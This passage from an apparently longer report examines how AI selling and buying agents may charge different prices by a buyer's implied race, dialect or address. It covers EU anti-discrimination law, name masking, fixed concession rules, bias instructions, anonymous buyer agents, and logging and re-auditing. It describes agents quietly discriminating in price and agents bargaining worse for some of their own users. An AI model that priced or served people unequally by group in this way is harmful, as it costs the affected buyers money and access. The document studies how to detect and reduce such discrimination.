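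An agent that reacts to names is harder to classify. If it charges more because of the ethnic origin a name suggests, that looks like direct discrimination, which a seller can justify only in very limited circumstances. If it charges more for any rare name, that looks like indirect discrimination. In either case, Washington would first need facts from which a court could presume discrimination, and the seller would then have to prove there was none. Courts accept statistics for this purpose, and a published paired audit could provide them to customers, who rarely have any.

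The EU's Race Equality Directive might protect a white buyer whose name the agent associates with another group. In a Bulgarian case, an electricity company installed meters six metres above the ground in mostly Roma districts, too high for residents to read easily. The Court of Justice held that the directive could protect a resident who was not Roma herself.

The two directives cover ethnic origin and sex, but not religion, age or disability, for which other EU directives protect people mainly at work. The two directives apply to goods and services available to the public and exempt some private dealings. A private owner's listing on a public marketplace has elements of both. National laws may be stricter.

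The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness but not agents that sell bicycles. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months. A separate rule requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, but Washington would still not know what Becker paid.

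### Hiding the name

One way to stop a name from affecting the price is to hide it from the agent until both sides have agreed on terms. A program can replace "Washington" with "Buyer 7" in every message and put the name back on the receipt. This takes little work, but the program also has to catch names in email addresses, signatures and attached files.

Even if the deployer hides buyers' names, the agent may still be able to guess their group from other cues, such as delivery addresses. Suppose an agent adds to each buyer's price $10 multiplied by the probability it assigns to that buyer being Black. If it could always identify the buyer's group from the name, Black buyers would pay $10 more than others. Now suppose the deployer hides the names but not the addresses. Thirty per cent of buyers are Black, and one district is home to 60% of the Black buyers and 20% of the others. From the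 address alone, a well-informed agent would put the probability at 56% for buyers in the district and 18% for everyone else. Black buyers would then pay $1.54 more than others on average.

Dialect would widen the average gap to $3.53 if 40% of the Black buyers and 2% of the others, wherever they live, used a feature of African American English in their messages. Hiding names would still remove about two thirds of the original gap, but the rest would be harder to detect because an audit that changes only the name would miss it.

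Pricing by location can produce racial price gaps even when nobody is trying to guess a customer's race. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes how the Princeton Review, an American tutoring company, set prices by neighbourhood, which led to higher prices in areas where many people of Asian descent lived. Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, warn that banning the use of race or sex in pricing may have little effect when a firm has enough other data.

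Hiding the wrong details can widen a gap in treatment, as Priyanshu and colleagues found when they hid users' jobs. A deployer can often give the agent the fact it needs without the identity cue. For example, a separate program could use the address to calculate the delivery cost and give the agent only the result, such as $12.

### Benchmarks and fixed rules

Telling the agent what an item is worth leaves it less to guess from a name, and doing so removed most of the gaps in GPT-4's price advice. Giving it only the owner's reservation price, the lowest price the owner would accept, is less useful. If a bicycle is listed at $120 and the owner would accept $80, the agent can still offer different buyers different prices within that $40 range. The deployer therefore also needs to give it a target price, which means paying for a good estimate of the bicycle's value.

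A fixed concession rule goes further because the model no longer sets the price. A program could open at $120, lower the price by $5 after each counteroffer and stop at $90, while the model only writes the messages. Two buyers who send the same offers then get the same prices, whatever their names. The deployer still has to check whether the agent treats buyers equally on deposits and reservations, and whether it misreads some buyers' offers.

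The rule could cost the owner money, since a buyer who discovers it can make six token counteroffers and pay $90. It can also lead to unequal prices for groups that bargain differently. If buyers from one group make two counteroffers on average and buyers from another make four, the first group pays $110 and the second $100.

Charging everyone the same price avoids that problem, but it can leave some buyers without a bicycle. In the model that Strack and Yang analyse, a seller with no competitors knows the most each buyer would pay. Pricing counts as non-discriminatory if, among buyers who cost the same to serve, both groups face the same distribution of prices, as they always do under a single price.

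Suppose a seller has two identical bicycles and would accept $80 for each. One buyer, from Becker's group, would pay up to $120, and the other, from Washington's group, up to $90. Charging $90 sells both bicycles for a total gain of $20, while charging $120 sells only one for a gain of $40, so a seller who wants the most money will charge $120. The second buyer then gets no bicycle, although any price between $80 and $90 would have left both him and the seller better off.

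The seller in Strack and Yang's model can charge different prices, as long as both groups face the same mix. Under this rule, the most profitable prices still exclude some buyers who would buy only at a lower price, and the group the rule was meant to protect may gain less than the other group. A seller with competitors has less power to set such prices, so the risk is probably smaller for used bicycles than for loans from the only lender in town.

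### Telling the agent not to discriminate

Instructing a model to avoid bias is easy, but the available evidence suggests that it works only partly. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answer yes or no to 70 requests, such as applications for loans and refunds. They varied the applicant's age, gender and background and tested five instructions against bias. The most effective one listed rules of equal treatment, told the model it was an unbiased expert and set out steps for reaching a decision. It reduced the average gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27%. A similar reduction would shrink the bicycle seller's $10 gap to $7.30.

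The five instructions were less effective with names. On average, they shrank the gap by 15% when the request stated the applicant's gender and background, but by only 9% when a name implied them. Models may be less able to ignore traits that are only implied, though the gaps with names were also smaller before the instructions were added.

When the requests stated the applicant's identity, both models favoured Black applicants, women and younger people, so an instruction to take special care with minorities could have widened the racial gap. Deployers that add an instruction should test for gaps in both directions.

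Huijzer and Chen tested old models on yes-or-no decisions, and there is little direct evidence on whether instructions work for current agents that bargain. Telling shopping agents to ignore the order of products did not significantly help. A deployer could reasonably add an instruction to a benchmark or a fixed rule, but shouldn't rely on it alone.

### Agents that hide their users

Washington could also protect himself by having his own agent buy the bicycle without revealing who he is. *Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes an agent that shops through its own account, pays with a single-use card and has the goods sent to a parcel locker. The seller learns nothing about the buyer's race, neighbourhood or past purchases, so it cannot use them to set a different price.

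Mukherjee and Chang argue that the same secrecy would make any remaining discrimination almost impossible to prove. To show disparate treatment, a buyer usually points to a similar person from another group who got better terms, but the other customers are also anonymous. To show disparate impact, the buyer needs to know how each group fared, and the seller has no record of that. American courts also dismiss complaints that don't include enough facts to make discrimination plausible. A buyer usually needs a lawsuit to get the seller's records, which would not contain those facts anyway.

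If an agent hid everything that identifies a buyer, losing the evidence of discrimination would matter less, because the seller could not single anyone out. The greater danger is an agent that hides enough to remove that evidence but still lets the seller discriminate. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that a shipping address, payment data or a device's technical details could identify buyers. The way their agents shop could also identify them, as in *When Agents Shop for You*. A seller might then charge buyers from one district more while its records show only numbered accounts.

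Mukherjee and Chang probably overstate the loss of proof. An auditor who sends test buyers to a seller knows which cues each buyer revealed, so the auditor can compare how they were treated without the seller's records. The companies that provide the agents also know who their users are and what prices they got. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that these companies could keep records and release them only under a court order. The agent's provider would then hold the evidence instead of the seller. Because a single user's records would not show a pattern, someone would have to decide who may compare the records of many users.

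An anonymous buyer also has no reputation. In the earlier example, a seller who wanted an expected $88 asked for $100 from a buyer with an 88% chance of turning up and paying. If anonymous buyers have an average chance of 80%, the seller asks them all for $110, including Washington. This removes any racial gap among these buyers, but if Washington is as reliable as the buyer in the earlier example, anonymity costs him $10. A marketplace could reduce this cost by certifying that an anonymous buyer has completed 40 purchases. But if sellers have turned Washington away more often in the past, he will take longer to build that record.

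Banks must verify their customers' identities, and landlords usually want to know who will live in their property, so anonymity is hardest for credit and housing, where unequal terms can cost people far more than on small purchases. Anonymity is easiest for small purchases, which federal law protects least. A lender could still use one system to check identity and another to set the terms without seeing the name, but this depends on the lender's cooperation.

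Sellers may also refuse to deal with agents. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, report that Amazon and other large platforms restrict automated access in their terms of service, and that some platforms have sued agent developers. They argue that a person who may use a website should normally be able to send an agent, and that agents should disclose whom they act for. This would protect buyers' access but make them less anonymous.

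Mukherjee and Chang suggest that refusing anonymous agents could conflict with civil rights law, because it lets sellers discriminate again. They compare such refusals to the laws that once forced free Black Americans to carry papers. Their legal argument faces obstacles, because the federal public accommodations law they cite covers places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, but not shops in general. A ban on agents also applies to everyone, so a challenge would probably have to rely on its unequal effects.

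Even without bans, the people most exposed to discrimination may be the last to have an agent, because agents cost money and take some skill to set up. Mukherjee and Chang propose funding agents publicly or providing them free, as public libraries do with internet access. Hiding users' identities from sellers also wouldn't stop an agent from bargaining less well for some of its own users, because the agent would still have that information.

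### What to log and when to test again

A deployer can't investigate a complaint about an agent's prices without knowing what the agent saw and did. For each negotiation, it should record:

- the exact version of the model, its settings, its full instructions and the tools it could use;
- every message as the partner sent it and as the agent received it, so that failures to hide a name are visible;
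- the asking price, target price, reservation price and concession rule in force at the time;
- every offer, deposit request, reservation and refusal, in order, including negotiations that ended without a deal;
- any change that a person made to the agent's decision.

Names and addresses should be stored separately, with restricted access. Otherwise, a log meant to reveal discrimination could give staff or other systems a new way to discriminate. Legal deadlines set a minimum for how long to keep the records. American lenders must generally keep consumer credit applications for 25 months, but applicants have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The AI Act requires those who use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

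Deployers can rarely tell from these logs how each group fared, because most don't know their customers' race. American lenders are generally not allowed to ask for it outside mortgages and a few other cases. Estimating race from names and addresses would bring back the errors that weaken name audits. A deployer can instead take a sample of real opening messages, remove the personal details, add names at random and send them to a test copy of the agent. This measures the disparity using messages that people actually write, and no customer pays a higher price because of the test.

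The deployer should repeat the paired audit whenever the developer updates the model and after any change to the instructions, tools, concession rule or program that hides names. Even a change meant to improve sales can bring back a gap. Because a hosted model may change without notice, the deployer should also run a smaller audit on a regular schedule.

After an update, the deployer should test the old and new versions on the same messages with the same names, in mixed order. In the earlier trust-game design, with 80 names per group and 25 runs per name, the disparity had a standard error of about $0.06. Testing the two versions on different names would give a standard error of about $0.09 for the change in disparity. Using the same names lowers this to about $0.05 if both versions react to individual names in the same way. The deployer should check the size of the new disparity as well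 as the change, since small increases can add up over several updates.

Before the first audit, the deployer should decide how large a gap in treatment would stop a release. If the new version exceeds that limit, the deployer can keep the old version running or use a fixed rule to set prices while looking for the cause.
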